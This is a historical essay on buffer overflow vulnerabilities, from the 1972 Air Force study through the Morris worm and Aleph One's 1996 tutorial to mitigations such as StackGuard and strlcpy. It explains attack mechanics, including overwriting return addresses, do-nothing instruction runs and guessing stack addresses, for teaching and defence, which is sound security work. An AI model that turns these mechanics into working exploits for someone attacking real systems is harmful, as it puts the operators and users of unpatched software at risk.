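# Buffer Overflows and the Move from Patching Single Bugs to Generic Mitigations

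## How an overflowing buffer takes over a program

A buffer overflow is a programming error in which a program writes more data into a region of memory than the region can hold, so the excess overwrites whatever is next to it. Often the program crashes. But if the overwritten memory determines what the program does next, whoever supplied the data can choose what it does and may gain control of the machine. The error occurs mostly in software written in C and C++. It became notorious in 1988, when the Morris worm used one to copy itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It is still common. The *Secure by Design Alert* that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published in February 2025 classes buffer overflows as "unforgivable defects", because effective remedies have long existed and many manufacturers do not use them.

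For years defenders dealt with overflows one program at a time, fixing each flaw after someone found it. From the late 1990s they also built protections that interfere with the attack whichever flaw it exploits. These protections can work because of what the attack does to memory, which is quite mechanical.

### Buffers, and why C does not measure them

A computer's memory is a long row of bytes, each identified by a number called its address. One byte holds one character of plain English text. When a program expects input, such as a user's name, the programmer reserves a stretch of consecutive bytes for it, called a buffer, and fixes the buffer's size when writing the code. When the program runs, one piece of code usually passes another only the address of the buffer's first byte, which doesn't show where the buffer ends.

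C's standard routine for copying text, `strcpy`, takes two addresses, one to read from and one to write to. It copies bytes until it reaches one with the value zero, which marks the end of a text in C. How much it writes therefore depends only on the length of the incoming text, not on the size of the destination. `gets`, which reads a line of input, has the same defect. A programmer can test the length first or use a variant of the copying routine that takes a maximum, but C does not require either.

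*StackGuard* (Cowan, Pu and colleagues, 1998), which introduced one of the first general protections, blamed both the C language and a programming style that put speed first and avoided error checks where possible. *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013), a survey of attacks and defences, adds that the C standard leaves the effect of writing past the end of an array undefined. A compiler (the tool that translates C into machine instructions) may therefore produce a program that keeps writing. Type-safe languages such as Java check every array access against the array's bounds, so the same mistake produces an error message.

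### The stack and the return address

Programs consist largely of functions, pieces of code that each do one job. When one function calls another, the processor pauses the first, runs the second, and then resumes the first at the instruction just after the call. Many places in a program may call the same function, so the function's code cannot contain the location to resume from. Instead, the program saves that location on the stack at each call.

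The stack is the region of memory that holds the working data of every function that has started but not yet finished. It is last in, first out, which suits function calls because the function that started last is the first to end. Each call adds a block called a stack frame. In the 1996 tutorial *Smashing The Stack For Fun And Profit*, the pseudonymous Aleph One lists what a frame contains: the values passed in by the caller, the function's local variables (including any buffers), and the data needed to restore the caller's state. That data includes the return address, which is where the program continues when the function ends, and the saved frame pointer, a fixed reference point from which the calling function locates its own variables. When the function ends, the processor restores the frame pointer, takes the return address off the stack and continues from that address.

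On Intel processors and many others, the stack grows downwards, towards lower addresses. The program stores the return address before it makes room for local variables, so the variables end up below it. A copy into a buffer runs upwards, so one that goes past the end of the buffer moves towards the return address and can overwrite it.

A stack that grew upward, toward higher addresses, would do little or nothing to prevent this. The copying routine has its own return address, which on such a stack would lie above the caller's buffer, in the path of the overflow.

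### A 32-byte input in a 16-byte buffer

For example, a function on a 64-bit machine might have a 16-byte buffer as its only local variable. Addresses on this machine are 8 bytes long, so the saved frame pointer and then the return address take up 8 bytes each at the next higher addresses after the buffer. The function copies a 32-byte input into the buffer without checking its length. In the table, addresses rise from top to bottom, in the same direction as the copy.

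| Bytes of the input | Where they land | What was there before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | The buffer | Space reserved for the input |
| 17 to 24 | The saved frame pointer | The calling function's reference point |
| 25 to 32 | The return address | The location just after the call |

The buffer and the saved frame pointer together take up 16 + 8 = 24 bytes, so the return address begins at byte 25 and ends at byte 32. An input of 10 bytes does no harm. One of 20 bytes damages the frame pointer: the function still returns to the right place, but its caller resumes with a wrong reference point for its own variables and will probably fail soon after. With 32 bytes the input has replaced the whole return address. (If the copying routine is `strcpy`, even a text of 16 characters is one too long, because the routine also writes the closing zero.)

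Real layouts are less tidy because compilers round sizes up and insert gaps. Aleph One's example ran on a 32-bit machine, where the saved frame pointer and the return address take 4 bytes each. With the same 16-byte buffer, the return address is therefore at bytes 21 to 24. He copied a 256-byte string of the letter A into the buffer. The code for A is 41 in hexadecimal, so the return address became 41414141, which was outside the program's memory, and the program crashed.

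The program crashed when the function returned, not when the copy overran the buffer. Until then, it kept running with a false return address on its stack. Nothing marked the address as false, because processors of that time kept no second copy to compare it with.

An accidental overflow usually ends in a crash of this kind, but an attacker chooses the bytes. In the classic attack, the input contains machine instructions as well as filler, and the 8 bytes that fall on the return address hold the location of those instructions, typically inside the buffer the input has just filled. Cowan and colleagues describe two goals that depend on each other: getting attack code into the program's memory and changing the return address to point to it. A single input can achieve both. When the function finishes, the processor fetches the return address and runs the attacker's instructions.

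Injected code runs with all the rights of the program that executes it. Attackers therefore favoured programs that ran as root, the Unix account with unrestricted powers, and usually injected a short sequence of instructions that opened a command prompt. This let someone with an ordinary account on the machine become root. If the vulnerable program took its input from a network connection, the attacker did not need an account.

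### What the attack needs

Szekeres and colleagues divide attacks on memory into six steps and show which kind of protection can interrupt each one. For the classic stack overflow the steps reduce to four conditions, all of which have to hold:

1. The write runs past the end of the buffer. Memory safety, the guarantee that a program cannot read or write outside the memory it is entitled to use, removes this condition.
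2. The function uses the changed return address and the change goes unnoticed. A stack canary removes this one: it is a value placed before the return address, and the program checks it before the function returns.
3. The attacker can predict the address to jump to. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) removes that knowledge by loading the program's parts at unpredictable addresses.
4. The bytes at that address run as code. Non-executable memory, which the processor refuses to run as instructions, removes this condition for the stack and other places that hold data.

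The attack needs all four conditions, so a defender who removes any one of them defeats it in this form. The conditions don't depend on the particular program or mistake, so a protection aimed at one of them can work on programs whose flaws nobody has yet discovered.

Only memory safety stops the overflow itself. The other protections let the overflow happen and try to make it useless to the attacker, who may still find a way around them. For instance, an attacker who cannot run injected bytes can point the return address at code already in the program.

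The prediction in the third condition can also be approximate. Cowan and colleagues note that attackers repeated the new return address several times, so that one copy would fall in the right place, and put a run of do-nothing instructions in front of the attack code, so that a jump to anywhere in the run would still lead to it. Exploits (inputs or programs that turn a flaw into something the attacker wants) could therefore tolerate small differences in the layout of the stack. Attackers still needed a rough location, which was easy to find in the systems Aleph One described because the bottom of the stack sat at a fixed address.

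### Overflows that leave the return address alone

Buffers outside the stack can also overflow. Some are in the heap, the region from which a program requests memory while it runs, when the amount needed isn't known in advance. Others are in global data, the variables that exist for as long as the program runs. Neither region holds return addresses, but both may hold other targets, such as function pointers, which are stored addresses of code that the program will call later. An overflow that changes a function pointer diverts the program the next time it calls through that pointer. The stack can hold function pointers too, and one attack that Cowan and colleagues collected, against a program named SuperProbe, overwrote a function pointer there instead of the return address.

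An overflow can do damage without overwriting any address. The researcher Steve Bellovin, quoted by Cowan (1997) on the security mailing list Bugtraq, said the first security problem of this type he knew of was in the login program of an early version of Unix, the sixth edition or possibly the fifth. The program kept its "logged in" flag right beside an input buffer, so an overlong input could change the flag. Szekeres and colleagues call this a data-only attack.

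Of the four conditions, the login flaw needs only the first. The attacker doesn't have to change a return address, aim a jump or run injected code. Of the protections in the list, only memory safety reliably prevents it. Newsham (1997) raised the general objection on the same mailing list, replying to the announcement of StackGuard that a tool that guards the return address leaves local variables, global data and the heap exposed. Cowan conceded the point that same day. He claimed only that the tool stopped most of the attacks he had been able to obtain. That claim depended on how attackers then worked, and could stop being true once they changed their methods.

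### Bugs and classes of bugs, patches and mitigations

A bug here means one mistake in one place, such as a call to `strcpy` made without checking the string's length in a particular version of a program. A class of bugs is all the mistakes of one kind, including those that nobody has found. Public catalogues number the two separately. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list has a number for each individual flaw, such as CVE-2022-0185 and CVE-2023-6549, which CISA cites among its examples of overflows. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) has a number for each kind of flaw, such as CWE-121 for overflows on the stack and CWE-122 for those on the heap.

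A patch changes one program to remove one particular flaw. A correct patch removes that flaw completely but does nothing about the next one. It also requires someone to discover the flaw, someone to write the correction and every user to install it. A generic mitigation blocks or hinders exploitation of a whole class of flaws, without anyone having to identify each flaw first.

Cowan and colleagues wrote that patches deal with the problem at its source, in the vulnerable program, whereas their tool dealt with it at its destination, the stack on which the overflow lands. They took this approach because, although any single overflow was simple to correct, thousands of lines of old code containing numerous errors were running with root privileges, and programmers were still writing new code in C. The designers of PaX, a set of protections for Linux, likewise left finding and fixing bugs to others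 and worked on containing the techniques attackers use to exploit them.

A mitigation such as StackGuard leaves the bug in place. When StackGuard detects an overflow, it ends the program, because the input has already corrupted an unknown amount of memory and the program cannot safely continue. A crash is much better than giving the attacker a root prompt, but an attacker who can send the same input again can crash the service again, and anyone who gets past the mitigation can still exploit the flaw. The program therefore still needs a patch. The mitigation mainly protects it until the patch arrives, which has no set date if the flaw is undiscovered.

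Even a generic protection covers only the code built with it. Cowan and colleagues tested an attack on `umount`, a Unix utility for disconnecting storage devices. When they rebuilt the utility with their protection, the attack still worked, because the faulty buffer was in the C library, shared code that nearly every program on the machine relied on. The attack failed only after they rebuilt the library as well.

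## A known weakness without a general remedy, 1972 to 1994

In 1972, a panel of specialists told the US Air Force in writing that a program that stores data without checking the destination can give its user control of the whole machine. Even after the Morris worm of 1988, defenders went on correcting programs one at a time. StackGuard, a generic mitigation, came out in 1998.

### What the Air Force learned in 1972

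In the early 1970s the Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. The alternatives were to run separate machines for separate kinds of work or to clear every user for the most secret data on the system, and both were expensive. The Air Force asked ten specialists from universities, companies and the National Security Agency to plan the research that would make sharing safe. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out their findings in two volumes. The panel addressed the findings to Major Roger Schell, who managed the project for the Air Force. The Air Force approved the study for public release, and a Commerce Department office distributed copies.

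An appendix to the second volume catalogues ways of attacking a shared computer. Anderson identified the major weakness of operating systems at the time as their handling of requests from users' programs. With each request, the program passes the system a list of addresses for reading and writing data, and the system should check that those addresses belong to that user. Because so many programmers worked on each system, Anderson thought one of them was almost bound to leave out an important check.

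He gives the example of an unnamed system with a routine that moved small amounts of data between the user's memory and the system's own. The routine did not properly check either address, so a user could make it overwrite parts of the monitor, the core of the operating system. By putting new code there, the user could "seize control of the machine".

This attack relies on much the same missing check as a buffer overflow and has much the same result, but strictly speaking it is not one, because the attacker specifies the destination directly and does not need to write past the end of a buffer. Anderson's account of an attack on a Honeywell 635 comes closer to a true overflow. The operators knew that users who could write machine instructions were dangerous, so they gave people at terminals only BASIC and a cut-down version of FORTRAN. The cuts happened to block one recognised way of breaking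 out of FORTRAN, which was to write file data past the end of an array. The attackers then found a jump statement whose destination the compiler did not check, filled an array with machine instructions and jumped to it. The attack worked without an overrun because the machine would run an array of numbers as code.

The panel had little faith in fixing such flaws as they turned up. "Tiger teams", groups that tried to break into systems to test them, had succeeded in every attempt the panel knew of. Anderson pointed out that fixing the flaws a team found gave no assurance that it had found them all, and that if a team failed to break in, the system's security was still unknown. The designers of existing systems had assumed a benign environment, so they had built controls to contain accidents. Anderson recommended starting again from a formal model of what the system had to enforce and deriving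 the design from it, which he thought might cut the cost of running computers with classified data by 20 to 40 percent.

The case against patching one flaw at a time was in print by 1972. The panel wanted a new kind of operating system instead. Its plan allowed interim repairs, but Anderson wrote that a system not designed for security had little chance of becoming secure by retrofit. StackGuard was a retrofit that made no system secure in Anderson's sense, but it was still useful because it made one common attack fail on software that people already ran. The panel wanted proof against a determined spy, and such partial protection would hardly have met that standard.

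The new system was not completed either. In August 1976 Air Force Systems Command ordered an end to the service's computer security work, including a project to rebuild the Multics operating system around a small, verifiable core. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) maintain that the work had been going well and had cost little by military standards. Schell had a stake in that judgement, since he was the major the panel had reported to.

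### Why Multics was less exposed

Multics was a time-sharing system, which let many people use one large computer at once. Its designers conceived it in 1965 as a public utility for customers who might have conflicting interests, and they made security a goal from the start. Karger and Schell later reviewed its published security problems and found "essentially no buffer overflows", which they attributed to the programming language and several hardware features.

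The developers wrote Multics in PL/I, which requires programmers to specify a maximum length for every character string. When the compiled program copies a string, it cuts off whatever exceeds that maximum, even with full length checking switched off. C has no such maximum. Karger and Schell write that programmers have to work very hard to produce an overflow in PL/I and very hard to avoid one in C.

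The hardware mainly limited the effects of mistakes. Multics marked memory as executable or not, and the processor would not directly run data as code. Karger and Schell rank this first among the hardware features because most overflow attacks involve a jump into data. Multics also divided memory into segments, and an address that ran past the end of one segment caused a fault instead of carrying over into another. This protected neighbouring segments from an overflow, but it did not protect variables in the same segment from each other.

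They also credit the Multics stack, which grew upwards, so an overflow ran into unused space and away from the function's own return address. This was probably the weakest of these features, since an overflow could still reach the return address of a separate copying routine.

These features were not unique to Multics. The Burroughs B5000, a commercial computer of the early 1960s, had non-executable memory before the Air Force issued its warning. It used a flag bit to tell code from data in memory, and its hardware would not execute data unless a privileged program had changed the flag.

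The Multics record needs some care as evidence, because both authors had worked on the system and a history of published problems includes only what somebody looked for and reported. Multics also had serious vulnerabilities of other kinds, which Karger and Schell found in an evaluation for the Air Force published in 1974. As a test, they planted a harmless back door on the development system at MIT. Honeywell, the manufacturer, unknowingly shipped it to the Pentagon, and nobody discovered it until about a year after the evaluation came out. The record does support the narrower claim that buffer overflows were rare and hard to exploit with the language and hardware Multics used.

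### The password buffer in early Unix

Unix took many of its ideas from Multics but ran on much smaller machines and, from the fourth edition in 1973, was written in C. The only known copy of that edition, including its source code, was found on a magnetic tape in 2025. Sigma star's *Fixing a Buffer Overflow in UNIX v4 Like It's 1973* (2025) examines several of its utilities and reports a bug in `su`, the program that gives a user root's powers in return for root's password. *Buffer overflow in /bin/su from UNIX v4* (Coopersmith, 2026), a summary for a security mailing list, explains that the program keeps the typed password in an array of 100 characters and that the loop that reads it never checks for the end of the array. MITRE's *CVE-2025-71263* (2026) lists the flaw with a severity of 7.4 out of 10.

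The bug could do more than crash the program. Casper (2026), replying on the same list, remembered that people had found it long before, and that a user could get in by typing a password followed by its encrypted form. To check a password, `su` encrypts what the user typed and compares the result with the encrypted password on file. From his reading of the code, the copy taken from the file was stored just past the buffer for the typed password. An overlong entry could overwrite that copy with the encrypted form the attacker had typed, which would then match the attacker's password.

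*Buffer overflow found/fixed in v4 tape ;)* (Toomey, 2026) quotes an Australian Unix newsletter of October 1978 that describes the same trick in `login`, the program that admits users to the machine. An administrator had left the system's source code readable for about half an hour. In that time students copied it, noticed that `login` did not check the length of the password, and used the flaw to make themselves root. Cleaning up took two days. Like the overwritten "logged in" flag that Bellovin recalled, this was a data-only attack, which stack canaries and non-executable memory do not prevent.

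Unix's developers knew that their programs had overflowable buffers. McIlroy (2026), who was at Bell Labs at the time, wrote that it was all too easy to decide nobody would ever type a 200-character line. Programmers fixed overflows when they happened, often because another program had generated a line longer than any person would write. Dennis Ritchie, the designer of C, once fed a line of a couple of thousand bytes to every program in the main Unix directory, and many crashed. *Bugs in V6 'dcheck'* (McIlroy, 2014) says the crashes surprised nobody and that the idea of turning an ordinary bug into a security hole "was not a commonplace back then".

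### The Morris worm

The worm, released on the evening of 2 November 1988, infected Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX and Sun Microsystems' Sun 3 computers running versions of Unix from the University of California at Berkeley. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) reconstructs how it worked from three reverse-engineered versions of its code.

The Internet Worm spread partly through an overflow in `fingerd`, a service that gave other computers information about a machine's users. `fingerd` read each request with the C routine `gets`, which does not check the length of its input. The buffer held 512 bytes, according to *(long) report on the Internet Worm*, which Ken van Wyk circulated in November 1988. The worm sent 536. The extra 24 bytes overwrote part of the stack, changing the return address of the program's main routine so that it pointed back into the buffer, where the worm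 had put a few VAX instructions. When the main routine finished, the processor ran those instructions, which started a command shell on the same network connection. The worm used the shell to install itself without needing an account or password.

All four conditions for the classic attack held. The stack layout was predictable enough for the worm's author to work out the new address in advance, and the VAX would run code placed on the stack.

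On a Sun 3, the same input only crashed `fingerd`, because the machine's processor could not run VAX instructions. Sun's version had no better defence, and the exploit failed there only because the worm carried no equivalent attack for the Sun 3.

(The report that van Wyk circulated explains the attack differently. There, the overflow replaced the name of a command that `fingerd` was about to run. Spafford's version is more reliable, since he lists the actual instructions that the worm placed on the stack.)

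The overflow was one of several ways the worm spread. `sendmail`, the program that delivered electronic mail, had a debugging option that let a remote machine supply commands in place of the recipient's address, and many vendors had left it switched on. The worm also guessed passwords. It tried variations on each user's name, then a built-in list of 432 words, then the machine's own dictionary, and it used any password it found to reach the same person's accounts elsewhere. Many machines also accepted commands from certain others without a password. The worm infected Suns by these other routes. The report circulated by van Wyk apparently credits `fingerd` with most of the worm's success, and it says that early accounts had wrongly blamed `sendmail`. Even so, a perfect defence against overflows would have slowed the worm but not stopped it.

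How many machines the worm infected is uncertain. Spafford says thousands. Later accounts usually repeat a figure of 6,000, a tenth of the roughly 60,000 computers that Eichin and Rochlis (1989) say were on the internet in *With Microscope and Tweezers*. The 6,000 figure is an estimate, reportedly made by applying the share of machines infected at MIT to the whole network. This is weak evidence because the worm could run on only two kinds of computer and other sites had a different mix. The disruption was clear, however. Copies of the worm were supposed to detect each other and thin themselves out, but one in seven skipped the check, and machines filled up with copies until some could do no other work.

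### Patches, a response team and a prosecution

By five the next morning, the Berkeley group that maintained the affected software had published interim steps to halt the worm's spread, and by that evening it had posted patches for all the flaws the worm used. The group also searched its network services for other uses of `gets` and found only one, in a program that set clocks.

Spafford also warned that `strcpy`, `sprintf` and several other standard routines had the same defect as `gets`, and that experienced programmers knew this but kept using them. The forthcoming C standard, he added, would make these routines permanent. He proposed new routines that take the buffer's size as an argument, followed by a review of every network service and privileged program to replace the old calls. This was the most general remedy on offer at the time, because it addressed a kind of mistake instead of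 a single bug. But it relied on people finding every unsafe call in each program, and it gave no protection against calls they missed or new ones written later.

Later in November the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which had funded much of the early internet, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. During the worm, some sites had disconnected from the network and missed the instructions for removing it. CERT gave people one place to report flaws and sent out advisories on how to fix them. This made patching quicker and better organised, but people still fixed one flaw in one product at a time.

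Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wrote the worm. In 1990 a jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 1991. The conviction might have deterred other students, but it did not protect other programs with flaws like the one in `fingerd`.

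### Why no general defence followed

One explanation for the lack of a general remedy is secrecy. Adam Shostack, a security specialist, argues in *Buffer Overflows and History*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, that people understood these attacks by 1972 but let the problem worsen in private. He credits the open publication of a tutorial in 1996 with prompting defences in compilers and operating systems, and thinks most of those defences would have been ready when the internet grew if the tutorial had come out in 1985.

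There is some evidence of secrecy. *Reflections on UNIX Vulnerabilities* (Bishop, 2009) starts from an unpublished report on Unix flaws written between 1981 and 1983. Six days after the worm struck, participants at a workshop held by the government's National Computer Security Center in Baltimore agreed not to release their reconstructions of its code to the public. Spafford thought this could only delay disclosure, and by early December he knew of at least eleven versions in circulation.

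But the essential facts were not secret. Anybody could obtain Anderson's study, and Spafford's analysis, which explained the attack down to the changed return address, appeared within a month of the worm. One of Shostack's readers made this objection and added that overflows did far more damage after the tutorial than before it. Another thought the older documents had never made clear how easy the attack was, which seems true of Anderson's study but less true of Spafford's analysis. The same reader doubted that anyone could tell whether the defences came from the tutorial itself or from the wave of attacks that followed it. If the attacks led to the defences, publishing in 1985 might have brought forward the harm as well as the defences.

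Programmers themselves cite the limits of early machines as a reason for omitting checks. scj (2014), who signs as Steve and took part in the early Unix work, recalled in the same discussion as McIlroy that programs and their data had to fit into 64 kilobytes or less, on slow machines, and that checking every array access was often impractical. Anderson had met a similar attitude in 1972. Systems did not erase memory between users because erasing took time and most users would not pay for it, although everyone knew that the next user could read what was left.

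The argument that bounds checks slowed programs down too much is convincing for a check on every array access in every program. It doesn't explain the missing check in `su`, which would have been one comparison per character typed at a keyboard. The argument also became weaker as computers got faster, and it hardly applies to `fingerd` in 1988, which read a single short line per request.

The remaining explanation is that people on the network trusted one another. *With Microscope and Tweezers* describes the internet of 1988 as a community of academic, corporate and government researchers who wanted to exchange information, and Bishop describes the setting in which Unix developed in similar terms. Colleagues treated a crash as a nuisance and blamed an overlong line on whoever typed it. Gilmore (2026), in *Buffer overflows from 1974*, adds that Unix was a research system, where getting the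 common cases to work at all was a much higher priority than making every case work. The Air Force saw the danger earlier because it assumed that one of the users might be a spy.

Trust was never complete, as the Australian students showed, but attackers were few and their attacks were rare enough to clean up by hand. The worm did not obviously change that. It was one program by one author, it destroyed no files, and patches closed its routes within a day, so an administrator in 1989 could reasonably conclude that patching had worked.

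The shortage of attackers fits the dates better than the other explanations. It accounts for both the indifference of the 1970s and the lull after 1988, when the technique was in print and cost was a weak reason for inaction. Cole (2026), another contributor to the Unix discussion, thinks it took the worm and then the tutorial to make people accept that overflows were a serious problem in many programs. The tutorial came eight years after the worm, and StackGuard followed two years later.

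## Published exploits and the limits of patching one bug at a time

On 13 February 1995, Thomas Lopatic, at the University of Munich, posted to Bugtraq a program he had used to break into his own group's web server. The server ran version 1.3 of httpd, free software from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois that many early websites used. Huddleston (1995) forwarded the message to a web security mailing list that evening, in *NCSA httpd 1.3 exploit script has been posted*, and said the fix was obvious.

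Lopatic compared the flaw to the one the Morris worm had used in `fingerd`. The server accepted requests of up to 8,192 characters but copied the requested address into a 256-character buffer while working out which file the visitor wanted. The stack on his Hewlett-Packard machine grew upwards, so the overflow replaced the return address of `strcpy` itself. For the attack to work, he needed the buffer's location and its distance from that return address. NCSA distributed a compiled version for these machines, so he could get both values from his own copy. For versions that people had compiled themselves, he suggested trying a range of likely values, since they had varied little between the compilers he tried.

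The obvious fix was to change one line to enlarge the buffer. Within two days Martikka (1995), in *Re: Vulnerability in NCSA HTTPD 1.3*, replied that the program had the same kind of flaw elsewhere and he could crash it through one in the logging code. The official patch from NCSA (1995) nevertheless changed only the function that Lopatic had attacked. On 24 February Lopatic warned that anyone who had installed only this patch was still vulnerable.

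Lopatic preferred to limit what the server read. *Fixing the NCSA HTTPD 1.3* (Lopatic, 1995) proposed this the day after he published the exploit. He later refined the fix to cut every requested address to 156 characters, so that the server could add a directory name of up to 100 characters and still fit the result into 256. That would protect many faulty copy operations at once, including some that nobody had found. The fix applied the idea behind generic mitigations on a small scale, but it worked for only one program, and its author had to know that program well.

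Eight weeks after the exploit, Phillips (1995) reported in *Still security holes in NCSA httpd 1.3R* that the patched server contained the same mistake. If a visitor asked for a file that did not exist, the server wrote the requested name, still up to 8,192 characters long, into a 256-character buffer for the error log. Phillips had told NCSA, which promised a patch but was slow to produce one. Less than three hours after the first report, he posted *ANOTHER hole in NCSA httpd1.3R*. He had also searched the source code and counted 123 lines that mentioned `strcpy` and 51 that mentioned `sprintf`, a routine that assembles text from pieces and has the same defect. Most of those lines may have been harmless, but somebody had to read each one to find out.

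### From one exploit to a method

Lopatic had published an exploit for one program. In October 1995, *How to write Buffer Overflows* (mudge, 1995) described how to construct one. Mudge was Peiter Zatko, a member of the L0pht, a Boston hacker group whose history Fisher (2018) records in *Microsoft Was Freaking Out*. He called the notes rough and said he wrote them as a reminder to himself. They concern an overflow in `syslog`, a logging routine that many programs share, on one version of Unix for Intel processors. Mudge lengthened the input until the crash showed that his filler had replaced the return address, then used a debugger to find the exact address where his instructions would sit. He thought a reader could adapt the procedure to other systems, but the address was correct only for his test program, and an attacker usually cannot run a debugger on the victim's machine.

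Elias Levy, writing as Aleph One, published *Smashing The Stack For Fun And Profit* in November 1996 in issue 49 of the online hacker magazine Phrack. He had moderated Bugtraq since that May. He explained what a stack is and assumed only a basic knowledge of machine instructions. He also addressed how to aim an exploit at a program whose memory the attacker cannot see, a problem that mudge's notes had left open.

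He found a way to attack without knowing the buffer's exact address. Every stack began at the same address and most programs had put at most a few thousand bytes on it, so an attacker could guess roughly where the buffer was. By his estimate, guessing the exact byte would still take at least a hundred tries, and perhaps a couple of thousand. He therefore filled half of the input with do-nothing instructions so that more addresses would work. In his example, nearly 300 addresses then worked instead of one, and the attack succeeded on the first try. Against `xterm`, a real program with an overflow in a library it used, he needed fewer than a dozen tries.

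Mudge's input also contained about two thousand bytes of do-nothing instructions, but only as filler. His return address pointed past them to one exact spot.

Aleph One also supplied reusable attack code for several systems and a program that built the malicious input from a few numbers, so attacking a new target mostly meant changing those numbers. For buffers too small to hold the attack code, he showed how to store it elsewhere in the program's memory. He ended by advising readers to look for overflows by searching source code for copying routines that do not check length and for loops that read one character at a time without a limit. The source code of free operating systems was public, and many commercial utilities were derived from it. Spafford had listed several of the same routines in 1988 so that programmers would replace them.

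### How many flaws were overflows

Aleph One presented the tutorial as an explanation of a trend that was already under way. He opened it by noting a large increase over the previous few months in overflows that people had found and exploited, and he named `syslog`, `splitvt`, `sendmail`, `mount`, the Xt library and `at` as examples.

CERT's advisories give a rough measure of what followed. *Classification of CERT/CC Advisories 1993–1998* (Sekar, 2001) sorts them by the kind of flaw and the technique that could stop an attack on it. Counting its overflow entries by year gives 1 for 1994, 3 for 1995, 6 for 1996 and 18 for 1997. CERT numbered its advisories up to 27 in 1996 and 28 in 1997, so the overflow share rose from 22 percent to 64 percent in one year.

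Those figures are approximate. Sekar warned that the advisories gave few details and that his list might contain errors. Two of the 1997 entries concern scripts on web servers and are probably not overflows. Without them, the share for that year is 57 percent. The 1994 figure means very little because CERT did not usually state the cause of a flaw at that time.

The advisories also lagged behind discovery. Aleph One cited the flaws in the Xt library and in `at` as known examples in 1996, but they appear in Sekar's list only under 1997. At least some of the jump after the tutorial therefore came from flaws that people had already found before it.

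The usual figure for 1998 is that 9 of 13 CERT advisories involved buffer overflows. *Buffer Overflow*, an undated lecture slide, gives 9 out of 12 for "this year", which may be the same count taken one advisory earlier. Nine is half of Sekar's total for 1997, but the share rose to 69 percent because CERT issued far fewer advisories overall. The share of advisories does not directly measure the number of break-ins. One advisory could cover several flaws, and CERT chose which flaws warranted an advisory.

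In *Towards automated detection of buffer overrun vulnerabilities*, Wagner, Foster and colleagues (2000) put overflows at 40 to 50 percent of recent security holes, twice the share they blamed on poor cryptography. They attributed the upward trend to better tools for attackers. Counts of the exact share differ, but by the end of the decade overflows clearly made up about half of the serious flaws reported.

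### The patch cycle

Cowan and colleagues described a two-step pattern in which a malicious user finds a hole in a highly privileged program and someone else then patches that program against that particular attack. They called the resulting protection "patchy". The attacker always acts first, and each patch leaves the next program as exposed as before. The NCSA server was a worse case because the next hole was in the same program.

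A patch also has to be installed on the vulnerable machines. Larochelle (2001) compared the Morris worm with Code Red, a worm that infected 250,000 servers in the summer of 2001. Code Red exploited an overflow in Microsoft's web server, even though Microsoft had released a patch for it about a month earlier.

The *SANS Network Security Digest*, which Cowan and colleagues quote, listed buffer overflows as the most common problem reported in May 1997. It attributed many of them to careless programming and said that elementary testing or code review would have caught them before release. OpenBSD's developers and the volunteers of the Linux Security Audit Project read through large programs by hand to find and remove overflows and other familiar mistakes. But auditors had already checked `lprm`, the Unix command that removes a job from the printer queue, when Chris Evans reported an overflow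 in it in April 1998.

Wagner and colleagues wrote a tool that found buffer overflows human auditors had missed. It reads C source code, estimates how long each string can get and how much memory the program has reserved for it, and prints a warning if the string could exceed that memory. They ran it on two programs that people had already audited by hand. In a 7,000-line package of Linux networking utilities, they found several new holes that an attacker could exploit from another machine. In `sendmail`, which had 32,000 lines, they found several more overflows that were probably not exploitable, including one that had been there for over three years and that several audits had missed.

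A simple search of `sendmail` found about 700 calls to unsafe string functions. The tool reduced these to 44 warnings, of which 4 were real errors. Without the tool, an auditor would have to check all 700 calls, and the evidence for any one of them may be spread over distant parts of the program. Even a very careful auditor will miss some errors, and the tool could miss some too.

### Copying with a limit

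The other remedy was to replace the routines. During the argument over the NCSA server, *Re: NCSA httpd 1.3* (Hayes, 1995) recommended the `snprintf` family, which works like `sprintf` but takes a maximum length. `strncpy` is the equivalent for `strcpy`. A call to one of these routines cannot write past the end of the buffer if the program passes the right maximum.

If the text is as long as the limit or longer, however, `strncpy` fills the buffer and leaves out the zero that marks the end of the text. With a 16-byte buffer and a 16-character text, the next routine to read the buffer keeps reading past its end. Programmers learned to add the zero themselves, but some put it in the seventeenth byte, overflowing the buffer by one byte. According to Wagner and colleagues, attackers' tools could by then exploit even an error that small.

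OpenBSD's developers introduced `strlcpy` in 1998 to remove this trap. It takes the full size of the destination, writes the closing zero if there is any room, and returns the length of the original text so the program can check whether the copy was cut short. The programmer must still give the right size and use the function everywhere. It also doesn't protect hand-written loops that store one character at a time, like the one that read the password in the early Unix `su`.

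A short example from Wagner and colleagues shows that a program can limit its input and still overflow a buffer. The program reads a line into a 128-byte buffer with a routine that stops at 128 bytes. If the line did not fit, the program builds an error message in a second 128-byte buffer from the words "Line too long" and the text it read. The message adds 16 characters to the contents of the full first buffer, so it needs 144 bytes. The code for handling overlong input therefore overflows the second buffer.

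Larochelle asked in 2001 why programmers were no better off than they had been in 1988. He cited ignorance, the difficulty of using C safely, and the mistakes that even security-aware programmers make. Better routines and more audits reduced the number of overflows per thousand lines of code, but an attacker needed only one in a privileged program.

### Whether publication produced the defences

Adam Shostack argued on the Shostack + Friends Blog that open discussion led to the general defences and that earlier secrecy had delayed them. This has become a common view. Open Source Security's *25 years of smashing stacks, fun, and profit* (2021), a podcast episode for the tutorial's anniversary, credits the tutorial directly with stack canaries.

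The dates are compatible with this. Casper Dik posted a way to make the stack non-executable on Sun's Solaris system on 2 January 1997, about two months after the tutorial, and Cowan announced StackGuard later that year. But the dates fit equally well if defenders were reacting to the attacks, which were increasing before the tutorial appeared. In their introduction, Cowan and colleagues justified StackGuard by citing the Morris worm, the continuing attacks and the failure of patching. This suggests the attacks were the main cause, although it does not rule out that the tutorial led to many of them.

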